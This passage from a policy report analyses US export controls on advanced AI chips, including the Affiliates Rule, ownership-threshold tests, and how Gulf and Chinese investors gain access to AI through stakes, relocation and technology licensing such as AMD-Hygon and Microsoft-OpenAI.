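The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rejected that reading on 31 May 2026. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), it reasoned that the headquarters requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce had only ever covered buyers without a headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country in Group D:5. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) acknowledges that the 2025 announcement had left exporters uncertain. Liu's *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese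 tech firms?* (2026) reports that lawyers saw the guidance as more a clarification than a new restriction, though Beijing criticised it.

BIS has the better argument about purpose, since it would have been strange to bar a company in Shanghai from buying Blackwell chips but let its office in Kuala Lumpur buy them. Its argument from the text is weaker, because by May 2025 the requirement for class "a" appeared only in a rule that enforcement officials had been told to ignore.

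The move also had the side effect of making the rule tougher on sellers. Under the 2023 version, an exporter needed a licence only if it had "knowledge" of where the buyer or its parent was based. Hogan Lovells note that the relocated version had no such condition. Liability was strict, so an exporter could break the rule without knowing who the buyer's parent was.

The public evidence on purchases during that year is thin. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), relaying Bloomberg's reporting, describes a gap that may have let Chinese firms buy Blackwell chips without licences, and adds that Trump administration officials disputed whether the gap existed. The article puts the gap at 18 months, but only a little over a year passed between the May 2025 announcement and the guidance. BIS's own document ends by telling readers where to find the procedure for voluntarily disclosing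 violations, which hints that some sales took place.

The guidance also covers data centres that already hold such chips. The EAR's General Prohibition Ten forbids anyone to deal with an item, or even service it, knowing that it was exported illegally. A strict reading of that rule could have shut down any cluster that a Chinese subsidiary bought without a licence. But the guidance allows "bona fide" data-centre operators who otherwise comply with the EAR to keep using, storing and servicing their chips "until further notice". A subsidiary that bought Blackwells in early 2026 could apparently keep running them, while the exporter that sold them bore the legal risk.

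### The Affiliates Rule and its suspension

The headquarters test covers advanced chips and closely related items. For other goods, BIS relies largely on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that BIS considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send a listed organisation some or all items the EAR covers, including many ordinary ones.

Before September 2025, listing a company did not cover its legally separate subsidiaries, so BIS had to find each one and list it by name. This could take much longer than registering a new company. BIS listed the Chinese server maker Inspur Group in March 2023, for example, but did not add six of its subsidiaries, including one in Taiwan, until March 2025.

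The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, took effect on 29 September 2025. It extends the restrictions on a listed organisation to any foreign company that is at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by listed parties. The stakes of different listed parties are added together. In the bureau's example, one listed company holds 35% of a firm and another holds 15%. The firm is restricted because the total is 50%, and it gets the stricter of its two owners' licensing terms, even if those terms come from the owner with the smaller stake.

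The rule also covered companies owned by parties on a separate list of military end users and by some parties under Treasury sanctions. Davis Polk's *BIS adopts 50% rule* (2025) points out that stakes are added together across these lists, so a company was restricted if a party on one list owned 30% of it and a party on another owned 20%. Liability was strict here too. Exporters could no longer rely on checking a customer's name against the government's screening list, because most of the newly restricted companies weren't on it. They had to find out who owned the customer, and if they knew that a listed party held a stake but couldn't determine its size, they needed a licence or an exemption before shipping.

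The rule was in force for only six weeks. On 1 November 2025, after trade talks with China, the White House announced that it would suspend the rule for a year, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS significantly expands application of export control restricted party lists* (2025). The suspension ran from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) provided for the rule to return automatically the next day unless the bureau acted again. The bureau estimated that the pause would save exporters from filing 245 licence applications. That is a small number for a measure it had called necessary to national security, although it leaves out sales that exporters would have abandoned.

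Just before the suspension of the Affiliates Rule was due to end, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it until 10 January 2027. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry matched this by extending its own suspension of controls on 16 American organisations for two months from 10 November, to carry out what the two governments had agreed in their eighth round of trade talks. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) also treats the American extension as part of the truce. Whether the rule returns in January therefore depends at least as much on the trade talks as on any new evidence about subsidiaries.

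During the suspension, the previous rule applies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), updated on the day the suspension began, confirm that listing a company does not by itself cover its separate subsidiaries or sister companies. A company that acts as a front for a listed one is probably still breaking the law, whoever owns it.

Even with the suspension, a wholly owned foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a licence for AI chips under the headquarters test, whether or not its parent is on the Entity List. The suspension therefore matters more for joint ventures whose ultimate parent is outside China, and for goods that the headquarters test doesn't cover, such as ordinary servers.

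### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic adopted an ownership test in September 2025, the same month as BIS. Its terms already barred customers in China and other unsupported regions, but Chinese companies could sign up through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. The new terms barred companies controlled by organisations in those regions, wherever they operate, including any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. Anthropic said that such customers could face legal demands to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and could use its models to develop competing ones. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the change would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

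This rule is wider than the Affiliates Rule, because it applies to companies from a whole country and not only to those on a list. Its enforcement is weaker, because Anthropic cannot fine anyone and has to work out who owns a customer from what the customer declares and what is publicly known. (Chinese users went on reaching Claude in other ways, which a later section describes.)

When Anthropic announced the change, OpenAI and Google still restricted their services mainly by the user's location. Neither had published a comparable ownership threshold, so a Chinese company's office in Singapore could qualify for their services but not for Anthropic's.

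### Working through an ownership chain

In this example, a data-centre company has its head office in Japan, a destination that does not in itself trigger a licence requirement for advanced chips. Some of its owners are headquartered in China and are on the Entity List, and independent Japanese investors hold the rest of the shares. The table treats the Affiliates Rule as if it were in force.

| Chinese stake in the Japanese buyer | Economic share | Headquarters test | Affiliates Rule | Anthropic's threshold |
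|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies hold 30% each | 60% | Probably not covered | Covered | Covered |
| One company holds 49% | 49% | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| One company holds 60% of a holding company, which holds 60% of the buyer | 36% | Covered | Covered | Unclear |
| One company holds 49% of a holding company, which holds 60% of the buyer, and also holds 40% of the buyer directly | 69.4% | Unclear | Probably not covered | Unclear |

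If two Chinese companies each own 30% of a buyer, neither has a majority, so it is hard to call either one the buyer's ultimate parent. BIS's May 2026 guidance uses the terms "ultimate parent" and "headquartered" without defining them. Under an ownership test that adds the stakes together, the total is 60% and the buyer is restricted.

The Chinese company owns 60% of the holding company, which owns 60% of the buyer, so it is entitled to only 36% of the buyer's profits (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36). The Affiliates Rule still covers the buyer, because BIS does not multiply the stakes. It treats the holding company as restricted because a restricted party owns at least half of it, and then counts the holding company's whole 60% stake in the buyer. Davis Polk compares this method, which comes from the Treasury, to a light switch. The headquarters test gives the same result more simply, because the chain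 of majority stakes leads to a parent in China.

The last row adapts another of Davis Polk's examples. The Chinese company is entitled to 69.4% of the profits, with 29.4% coming through the holding company (0.49 × 0.6) and 40% directly. Because it owns less than half of the holding company, the Treasury would disregard the holding company's stake and count only the direct 40%. Davis Polk think BIS would probably do the same, though BIS has not said so explicitly. If the Chinese company bought one more percentage point of the holding company, the holding company's entire 60% would count, and the total would rise from 40% to 100%.

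The method makes more sense as a rough test of who can give orders than as a measure of Chinese ownership. It restricts the company with a 36% Chinese interest because the owner of a majority of a majority can usually outvote everyone else. But it works badly for the company with a 69.4% interest, which it leaves unrestricted, because a shareholder with 40% of a company and 49% of its majority owner will usually get its way.

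Anthropic has not explained whether "indirectly" means multiplying the stakes or following the chain link by link. Multiplying would bar the last buyer but not the one with a 36% interest, and following the chain would do the reverse. The firm in BIS's example, with stakes of 35% and 15% that add up to exactly 50%, falls under the Affiliates Rule but not under Anthropic's threshold, which requires more than 50%.

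### Control without a majority

The Affiliates Rule does not cover a company in which a restricted shareholder owns 49%, even if that shareholder also appoints the managing director, lends the company the money for its chips and is its only large customer. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* quotes the bureau's answer that the test is ownership, not control. A large minority stake or shared directors are "red flags", signs of possible diversion that an exporter must look into before it ships. BIS can also list a particular company whose restricted owners hold less than half, and when it issued the rule it invited comments on whether the threshold should be lower. A lower threshold would cover more companies that a Chinese shareholder runs, but also more in which a Chinese fund is a passive investor.

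Anthropic's rule refers to control, so the company can refuse a customer that falls below the ownership threshold, but it has not published a method for deciding who controls a customer.

The November 2026 rule on renting closes part of this gap for chips. Suppose the Japanese company with a 49% Chinese shareholder buys 1,000 B200s lawfully. It may use them for Japanese customers, but it needs a licence once it supplies the shareholder in China with the computing power of about 334 of them. Part-owned companies that are truthful about who uses their machines are therefore much less useful to their Chinese owners as a source of computing power than they were in October.

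### Nominee owners

A nominee holds shares in their own name for someone else. If a Singaporean lawyer holds all the shares of a new company for a Chinese client, the company register shows no Chinese ownership, and anyone who relies on the register will get the wrong answer from all three tests.

A front company that buys for a restricted one is probably breaking the law even while the Affiliates Rule is suspended, whereas a genuine 49% stake is a legal loophole. But front companies are hard to detect. An exporter who knows that a listed party has a stake in the customer must establish its size, but a competent nominee leaves no sign that the stake exists. ArentFox Schiff found nothing in BIS's guidance on how much investigation it expects when nothing suggests a problem with a customer's ownership. Strict liability gives sellers a reason to look harder, but a seller in California has few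 ways to discover a private agreement between a lawyer in Singapore and a client in Shenzhen. Where the money for the purchase came from and who uses the machines will often be better evidence than the share register.

### Manus and the company that moves

A company can also leave the restricted category by moving its headquarters. In March 2025, a start-up with its main offices in China launched Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research and building websites. The start-up did not train its own leading model and built Manus partly on Anthropic's Claude. Within months it moved its headquarters to Singapore and dismissed much of its Chinese staff.

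After the move, the headquarters test would treat Manus as Singaporean if its managers really run it from there. The fifty percent tests would not obviously apply either, because its Chinese founders are individuals rather than companies based in China, and its outside investors included the American firm Benchmark as well as Tencent. The same people with the same product could therefore go from being covered by the American rules to falling outside them within a few months, without hiding anything.

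Meta announced at the end of December 2025 that it would buy Manus, reportedly for more than $2 billion. Meta said no Chinese ownership would remain and Manus would stop operating in China. In January 2026 China's Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether the sale complied with Chinese law on technology exports and overseas investment. In April China's state planning agency prohibited the acquisition and told the companies to undo it.

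The Chinese government thus claimed authority over a company that the American tests would class as non-Chinese. This weakens the case for relying on a headquarters address, since part of the reason for restricting Chinese companies is that Beijing can compel them to cooperate. It does not show that every firm with Chinese founders is under Beijing's control, because intervening to stop a sale to an American buyer is different from ordering a company to hand over chips or data. But an official deciding whether a relocated company is still Chinese would learn more from where its engineers work and which government can block its sale than from its registered head office.

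## Taking a stake in an AI developer or data centre

An investor can buy part of a company that already has advanced chips, such as an AI developer or the owner of a data centre, instead of buying the chips themselves. Among foreign investors, state-backed funds from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have attracted the most attention in the United States. Neither country is under a US arms embargo, but since 2023 exporters have needed licences to send them advanced chips, partly because American officials feared that the chips would end up benefiting China.

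### What a stake carries

A developer's chips and model weights belong to the company, and a shareholder has only the rights that company law and the investment contract provide. Owning 2% of a developer with a million chips doesn't entitle an investor to use 20,000 of them.

| What a stake may carry | Does it give the investor use of AI? | Does it trigger US screening of a minority stake? |
|---|---|---|
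| Share of profits | No | No |
| Vote at shareholder meetings | No, unless the votes amount to control | No, unless the votes amount to control |
| Board or observer seat | Not directly | Yes |
| Unpublished technical information | Partly, since it can help the investor build its own | Yes |
| Reserved computing capacity | Yes | Not by itself |
| Influence over where data centres are built | Only if the investor can then use the chips | Sometimes |

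A director learns about a developer's plans, finances and large customers, and helps to choose its executives, but does not need a copy of the weights. Technical information is more useful to a competitor, since an account of which training methods failed could save it months of expensive experiments.

An investor can reserve computing capacity through a supply contract, which it may sign when it buys shares. Among the leading American developers, computing power mostly flows from investor to developer. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, Google bought about $10 billion of them and Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, bought about $1 billion. Microsoft also received a licence to OpenAI's technology, which the next section covers.

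Anthropic's listing also shows that a company can raise money from investors without giving them control. It created five classes of common stock and sold only one, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, explains that a single special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and that a separate trust elects most of the directors. No outside investor can outvote the founders, however much it pays. Even Amazon, one of the largest backers, has a 12% cap on its stake, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

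Even an investor with no votes can have influence through money it has not yet paid, because a developer that needs the next instalment has a reason to listen. Rijo reports, for example, that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets.

### How the United States screens foreign stakes

CFIUS, the committee that screens foreign investment, can review any deal that would give a foreign investor control of an American business. Unlike the fifty percent test for exports, its test for control has no fixed threshold and depends on whether the investor could decide important matters for the company.

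The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) extended the committee's reach to some stakes that fall short of control. The stake must be in a "TID US business", where the letters stand for technology, infrastructure and data. Such a business works with critical technologies (largely items under export control), runs certain kinds of infrastructure, or holds sensitive personal data about Americans. As FindLaw's *Covered investment* sets out, CFIUS can review a minority stake in one of these businesses if it gives the foreign investor any of the following:

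- access to important technical information that the business has not made public
- a seat on the board, an observer's place there, or the right to nominate someone
- a part in substantive decisions about critical technologies, sensitive data or covered infrastructure, other than by voting shares

Because of the exception for voting shares, a foreign fund can own a few per cent of an AI developer and vote its shares without giving CFIUS grounds for a review. A contract for computing power doesn't give CFIUS grounds either. If the same fund bought 5% of an American cloud company and separately rented 10,000 of its chips, CFIUS would treat the rental as an ordinary purchase.

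It has also become less clear which model developers count as TID businesses. The weights of closed models used to count as a critical technology because they had their own export classification, but BIS removed that classification in November 2026. Without it, the most direct argument for covering a developer no longer applies, though a developer may still qualify if it holds other controlled technology or enough sensitive data.

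Investing through a fund is the main way for a stake to fall outside the rules. *Specific clarification for investment funds*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), gives the example of a foreign investor who puts money into a fund that owns part of a TID business. The investor also sits on the fund's advisory board and offers industry expertise. CFIUS still has no jurisdiction over the indirect stake if a general partner who isn't foreign exclusively manages the fund, the investor can't control the fund's decisions or dismiss the general partner, and the investor gets none of the three rights listed above.

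This is a sensible place to draw the line if the concern is access to AI, because such an investor receives only a financial return. But it is hard to know whether a fund keeps to these terms in practice, because conversations between a fund manager and a large client leave few records. In 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported court testimony that SpaceX, which has since become the parent of the AI developer xAI, accepted Chinese money if it came through offshore vehicles. ProPublica did not report that those investors had obtained any technology.

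Most filings with CFIUS are voluntary, but some investors backed by foreign governments must file, and so must some buyers of businesses with critical technologies. The eCFR text on these mandatory declarations exempts funds run on much the same terms as the one in the example. If nobody files, the committee can open a review after the deal closes and order the investor to sell.

The Trump administration wants faster reviews for investors it trusts. A presidential memorandum of February 2025 called for a fast track for allies and partners. According to Pillsbury, this explicitly includes sovereign wealth funds investing in advanced technology. Investors using the fast track would have to avoid partnering with America's adversaries. Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program* lists the proposed criteria, which include a record of past filings, a clean compliance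 history, and limited ties to adversary countries in ownership, management, staff and supply chains.

The program is still a pilot, in which frequent investors answer a long questionnaire before they have a particular deal to file. Officials expect to introduce the full program in 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*). CFIUS states that the program will not change which deals the committee can review. The main effect on the Gulf funds may come before the program is introduced, since a fund that hopes to qualify has a reason to sell its Chinese holdings now.

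### Rain AI and the FTX shares

Rain AI was a small Californian company designing chips inspired by the brain, and Sam Altman of OpenAI was an early investor. Prosperity7, a venture fund of the Saudi state oil company Aramco, was a lead investor when Rain raised $25 million in 2022. Bloomberg's *US Compels Saudi Fund to Exit AI Chip Startup Backed by Altman* (2023) reports, citing unnamed sources, that CFIUS later told the fund to unwind the deal. The fund sold its shares to an American investment firm.

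Nobody has shown that Prosperity7 gained any technology. Bloomberg describes Rain's chips as early-stage, and the contract that would show the fund's information rights isn't public. Still, CFIUS was willing to undo a small investment from a friendly country at a time when officials were worried about Gulf funds' ties to China. A forced sale doesn't take back what the investor has learned, so it works much better against future influence than against past leaks.

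By contrast, CNBC reported in March 2024 that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers for FTX's shares in the company on national security grounds, and that the shares carried no votes (reposted by Newsio, 2024). FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had bought about 8% of Anthropic for $500 million before collapsing, and its administrators sold the shares to repay customers. Anthropic could exclude the Saudis because its founders had the right to reject buyers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*.

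The largest buyer nevertheless came from the Gulf. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* reports, citing court documents, that ATIC, a company linked to Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund Mubadala, agreed to pay nearly $500 million for 16 million shares. That was a little under 3% of Anthropic at its valuation of about $18 billion that winter.

ATIC's only demonstrable gain was a claim on profits. That claim became very valuable, as investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, but it gave ATIC no more access to Claude than any paying customer had. When the law permits a sale, much can also depend on which investors the developer chooses. Anthropic turned away one Gulf monarchy and accepted money linked to another.

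### G42 and Microsoft

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that received American money, is the best-documented case of a Gulf company gaining access to advanced AI through an investment. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser. G42 had used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, and its investment fund had held shares in ByteDance. In January 2024 the chairman of the House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42. The company denied alleged links to China's military.

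G42 promised to remove its Chinese equipment, and its fund sold its Chinese holdings. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined its board. G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud, and the two companies signed a binding agreement on security and responsible use, which they had developed with the American and Emirati governments.

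G42 therefore gained access to American computing through its new shareholder's cloud by accepting an American investor and giving up Chinese suppliers. Microsoft gained a board seat from which it could watch what G42 did. An intelligence official might value that more than a promise on an export form. However, a director sees only what the management reports, and Microsoft had a commercial interest in the partnership going well.

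Microsoft says that it then obtained licences under President Biden to bring chips equivalent to 21,500 Nvidia A100s, an older model, to its data centres in the UAE. In September 2025 the Trump administration licensed the equivalent of another 60,400. Microsoft credited the earlier approvals to its work on the security conditions that the licences required. Microsoft is an interested party, but its account fits the order of events and makes the safeguards a likelier cause of the licences than the shareholding alone.

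### MGX, Humain and the chip licences

MGX is Abu Dhabi's investment company for AI. G42 and Mubadala launched it in 2024, and Sheikh Tahnoon chairs it too. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports that MGX owns stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reports that MGX co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026. MGX joined Anthropic's $65 billion round that May. It also helps finance Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project in the United States.

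MGX has not disclosed any right to these developers' weights or computing power. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026), which is highly critical of the investment, judges that MGX's stake in Anthropic is probably small and its influence limited. It also cites internet records suggesting that G42 and MGX had set up their systems so that staff could use Claude. Any company in a country that Anthropic serves can buy the same access, so the records don't show that MGX gained anything extra from its shares. Stargate's investors similarly get a return, while OpenAI uses the machines.

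Humain, an AI company that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up in 2025, announced in February 2026 that it had invested $3 billion in xAI. Before that announcement, the two companies had agreed to build a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia. Humain could gain access to a large number of advanced chips through that earlier agreement, because it would own the site.

The two governments obtained many more chips through agreements with Washington. In May 2025 President Trump visited the region with technology executives. The United States and the UAE announced that G42 would build a campus of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. Nvidia said it would supply Humain with 18,000 of its newest chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each if they met security and reporting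 requirements. Each allowance is more than twice the number of chips that Tencent arranged to rent through Japan.

The dates show which investments could have helped to secure a licence. MGX had invested in OpenAI and xAI before the May 2025 agreement, so those stakes could have helped. It first invested in Anthropic three months after the November licences, and Humain announced its investment in xAI at about the same time. These later investments can't have caused the licences unless the investors had privately promised them beforehand, and no evidence of that has emerged.

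There is better evidence that investment in general was part of the deal. Under the May 2025 agreement, the UAE committed to building or financing data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. According to press reports, the Commerce Department approved the first large chip sales that October, after the UAE made concrete plans to match them dollar for dollar with American investments. Investment looks like a real condition of these licences, but the condition was to spend in the United States rather than to take a stake in any particular developer. The US government also weighed security promises and the risk that the Gulf would buy from Huawei instead.

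Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) describes the administration's approach as transactional and aimed partly at self-enrichment. That charge rests mostly on a different investment, MGX's $2 billion stake in the exchange Binance. In May 2025 the Trump family's cryptocurrency company announced that MGX would pay for the stake with the company's digital currency. The *New York Times* examined that deal alongside the chip agreement and found no evidence that one had been explicitly offered for the other. The timing justifies an investigation but doesn't prove that one deal was made in return for the other.

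These two countries have probably gained more from influence over where data centres are built than from any other benefit in the table. A cluster in Abu Dhabi is subject to Emirati law and depends on Emirati electricity, even when an American company operates it. In a crisis, the Emirati government could seize it or cut off its power. The United States could respond by withholding repairs, software and new chips, so neither side would have full control.

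### Anthropic's case for Gulf money, and its critics

Anthropic opposed large data centres in the Gulf and then sought investment from the region. WIRED's *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments* describes a July 2025 message to staff in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why. He estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and thought it would be substantially harder to stay at the frontier without that money. Competitors were already taking it, and some seemed willing to carry out their largest training runs in the region.

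The argument depends on distinguishing money from what Amodei called the supply chain of AI. A government with chips on its territory might use them for military advantage or to pressure democracies, while an investor with a "narrowly scoped, purely financial" stake could do neither. Amodei also thought it consistent to support a ban that applied to everybody and, once that effort had failed, to do what everybody else was doing.

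Amodei accepted that the investment would enrich dictators, and saw a further danger in future funding rounds. A fund that might invest again has "some soft power" because the developer will hesitate to refuse its requests, and Amodei worried that investors might not provide the largest sums without concessions on other things. The plan was to find out how much Anthropic could raise without conceding anything, and to refuse if investors asked for concessions.

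The distinction between money and supply chain is sound for the narrow question of access. Nothing public shows that a Gulf investor has obtained Anthropic's weights, technical secrets or reserved computing power. The prediction about soft power is harder to test, because a company that yields to an investor may never propose a policy the investor would dislike. Anthropic's standards did shift. In early 2024 it refused Saudi money on security grounds, but by summer 2025 it was seeking money from the UAE and Qatar. WIRED notes that it had not said whether its position on Saudi Arabia had changed.

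Critics object more to Anthropic's choice of partners than to any leak of technology. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that the UAE resembles China in its extensive use of AI for surveillance, and that taking Emirati money makes Anthropic's case against authoritarian governments look cynical. He broadly agrees with Anthropic, though, about restricting chip exports to China. The two views are consistent, because a profitable investment can strengthen a repressive government even if it brings no access to AI.

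The public listing should reduce any single fund's influence over Anthropic. Zinner puts the company's proceeds at about $117 billion after costs, including the private sale to its suppliers. Because it can raise that much through a listing, it has less need to please a fund in Abu Dhabi. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) counts roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power, against $131 billion in hand before the listing. Revenue will have to pay for much of the rest. If growth slows, Anthropic may need large private investors again, and they will have more bargaining power.

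### American money in Chinese developers

American investors also buy stakes in Chinese AI companies. The US government's outbound investment rules limit this because of what a Chinese company gains from its American investor, whereas CFIUS is concerned with what a foreign investor might learn from an American company. The Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) cites the 2023 executive order behind the rules, which described these gains as including "intangible benefits" that help companies succeed. An experienced investor can offer management advice, contacts and a reputation that attracts staff and more money.

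The US outbound investment program took effect on 2 January 2025. It requires Americans to notify the Treasury of some investments in Chinese AI, chip and quantum companies, and prohibits others. Whether an AI investment is prohibited or only requires notification depends on what the system is for and how much computing power its developer used to train it. The Treasury received only about 100 notifications in the first 21 months.

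*Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026) reports that a Chinese fund controlled by the American company Amidi invested $92,478 in Noematrix, a robotics company in Shanghai, and that Amidi did not notify the Treasury. The fine was more than twice the investment. The rules only required Amidi to report the deal, so the case shows that officials will enforce the reporting requirement, but not how they would treat a prohibited investment in a leading developer.

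Congress wrote the program into law in December 2025, and the Treasury proposed much stricter rules on 22 October 2026. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* explains that the rules would drop the thresholds for computing power and prohibit investment in Chinese developers of any AI system, including agents, robots and self-driving vehicles. The Treasury invited comments until 7 December, and the law requires a final rule by 13 March 2027.

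The proposal would also cover companies under Chinese "control or direction", whether through contracts or ownership, and would consider where a company mainly does business. Rhodium Group thinks this is meant to prevent a repeat of the Manus case, in which the Treasury struggled to justify reviewing an American fund's investment after the start-up had moved to Singapore. The new test would catch some of the relocated and part-owned companies that the export rules miss, but it would only stop Americans from investing in them. A Chinese developer that can raise money at home or in the Gulf would lose its American backers' advice and contacts, but could still pay for its chips.

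## Licensing technology instead of buying it

A company that cannot buy a technology may still be able to license it. A licence here means a contract that lets another company use the owner's technology, usually for a fee, unlike an export licence, which is a government's permission to ship an item. Nobody has publicly documented a restricted company using an exclusive licence to get round American controls on AI. Other licensing arrangements have given Chinese companies more access. One gave a Chinese company the design of a modern server processor, and another allows Microsoft to sell OpenAI's models to Chinese companies that OpenAI itself won't serve in China.

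### What a licence can deliver

| What the owner provides | What the licensee can do | What it has left when the licence ends |
|---|---|---|
| A chip design | Have the chips made, and perhaps modify them | The finished chips and its engineers' knowledge |
| Model weights | Run the model on its own machines, and usually adapt it | A copy of the file, unless it deletes it |
| The right to host a model | Run the model in its data centres and sell the outputs | Its customers, and the file if it breaks its promise to delete it |
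| The right to resell access | Sell the use of a model that another company runs | Its customers |

Under an *exclusive* licence, the owner promises not to give anyone else the same permission within a stated field or territory. In the strict legal sense, the owner also stops using the technology there itself. Under a *sole* licence, the owner can keep using the technology but can't license it to anyone else. A *non-exclusive* licence leaves the owner free to license it to anyone. Companies use "exclusive" loosely in their announcements, and some licences they describe that way are closer to sole ones.

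A company trying to get round an American export control would normally be content with a non-exclusive licence, because exclusivity doesn't change what it can do with the technology. A server maker with a processor design can produce the same chips whether or not its competitors also have the design. It might pay extra to keep the design from them, but that wouldn't help it get round the control, and an exclusive deal attracts attention.

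Exclusivity can also force everyone else to get a technology through a single licensee. Arm, the British company whose processor designs are in nearly every phone, sold 51% of its Chinese business to a group of mostly Chinese investors in 2018 for $775 million. The new company, Arm China, which Arm doesn't control, got the exclusive right to license Arm's designs to customers in China. When Arm China's board voted to dismiss its chief executive in 2020, he held on to the company's official seal and stayed for almost two years.

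Even this licence, an exclusive right to distribute designs in China, did not exempt its holder from export controls. In December 2022 the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba could not obtain Arm's most powerful server designs because Arm had concluded that the American and British governments would not approve the export.

### AMD and Hygon

In 2016, the American processor designer AMD made the best-known licensing deal of this kind with Tianjin Haiguang Advanced Technology Investment (THATIC), which Smith (2016), in *China Calling*, describes as an investment arm of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. AMD would supply designs and engineering help for server processors, and THATIC would supply the money and the remaining engineers. AMD was to receive $293 million plus royalties on sales. It had received $52 million by the time it announced the deal, according to Design And Reuse's *AMD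 Licenses x86 To China*.

The processors used x86, the set of basic instructions for which most server software is written. AMD and Intel share the rights to x86 under an agreement that restricts passing them on, and Design And Reuse thought Intel might object. AMD and THATIC dealt with this by setting up two joint ventures in Chengdu. AMD owned 51% of the first, which held the x86 rights, so the rights stayed under AMD's control. This venture also arranged for factories to make the chips. THATIC controlled the second, in which AMD owned only 30%. The second venture did most of the work of adapting the design and sold the finished processors under the Hygon name.

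This arrangement was built around a private contract with Intel, not export law. AMD says it briefed the Defense and Commerce Departments starting in 2015, and that Commerce told it the technology was not restricted. The ventures would still be awkward to classify under the ownership tests described earlier, because a 50% threshold would exclude the company that held the x86 rights, which had a 49% Chinese stake, but include its sister company, which had a 70% stake.

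Hygon's first processor, Dhyana, appeared in 2018. It was very similar to AMD's Epyc server chip but used Chinese encryption standards in place of the usual ones. Hygon had no record in x86 processors, yet it went from a contract to a competitive product in about two years, which few firms have done when starting from scratch.

In June 2019, BIS put THATIC and both joint ventures on the Entity List, along with the supercomputer maker Sugon, an important shareholder in Hygon. BIS cited Sugon's work for China's military. AMD stopped helping the joint ventures. It is hard to say how much technology the listing blocked, because AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had said a few weeks earlier that the licence covered a single generation and that no more would follow.

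Hygon kept the technical knowledge it already had when the US added it to the Entity List in 2019. It continued to sell processors and develop new ones from the existing design, joined the Shanghai stock exchange in 2022, and had sales of about 9.2 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) in 2024. AMD's accounts show that the licence survived in part, with $102 million of licensing income recorded in 2022, three years after the Entity List decision. Hygon now sells AI accelerators too, but the 2016 deal was for general-purpose server processors. The deal also came six years before the first controls on AI chips, so it can't be an example of evading them.

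A similar deal for an AI chip would need BIS's approval today, because the controls cover the technology for developing and producing advanced chips as well as the chips themselves. A licensee would also have to find a capable factory willing to make the chip, since the design is of limited use without one. The November 2026 rule, explained in an earlier section, makes that harder for Chinese designers. Because officials cannot recall a design, manufacturing is the better place for them to act where they still can.

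### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models

In September 2020, Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3, then the world's largest language model. Its 175 billion weights, at 16 bits each, make a file of 350 gigabytes, which would fit on a laptop.

OpenAI (2020) announced the same deal without using the word "exclusive". It said the licence was for Microsoft's own products and services, and that developers would keep using GPT-3 through OpenAI's API. Cai (2020) reported that a Microsoft spokesperson had confirmed that the exclusive part was access to the underlying code, so other companies could pay to use GPT-3 but could not get the model itself.

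The companies have since changed the terms several times:

| Announced | Microsoft's rights | Who may host OpenAI's API | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Models and infrastructure, for use in Microsoft's products | Azure only | To 2030 |
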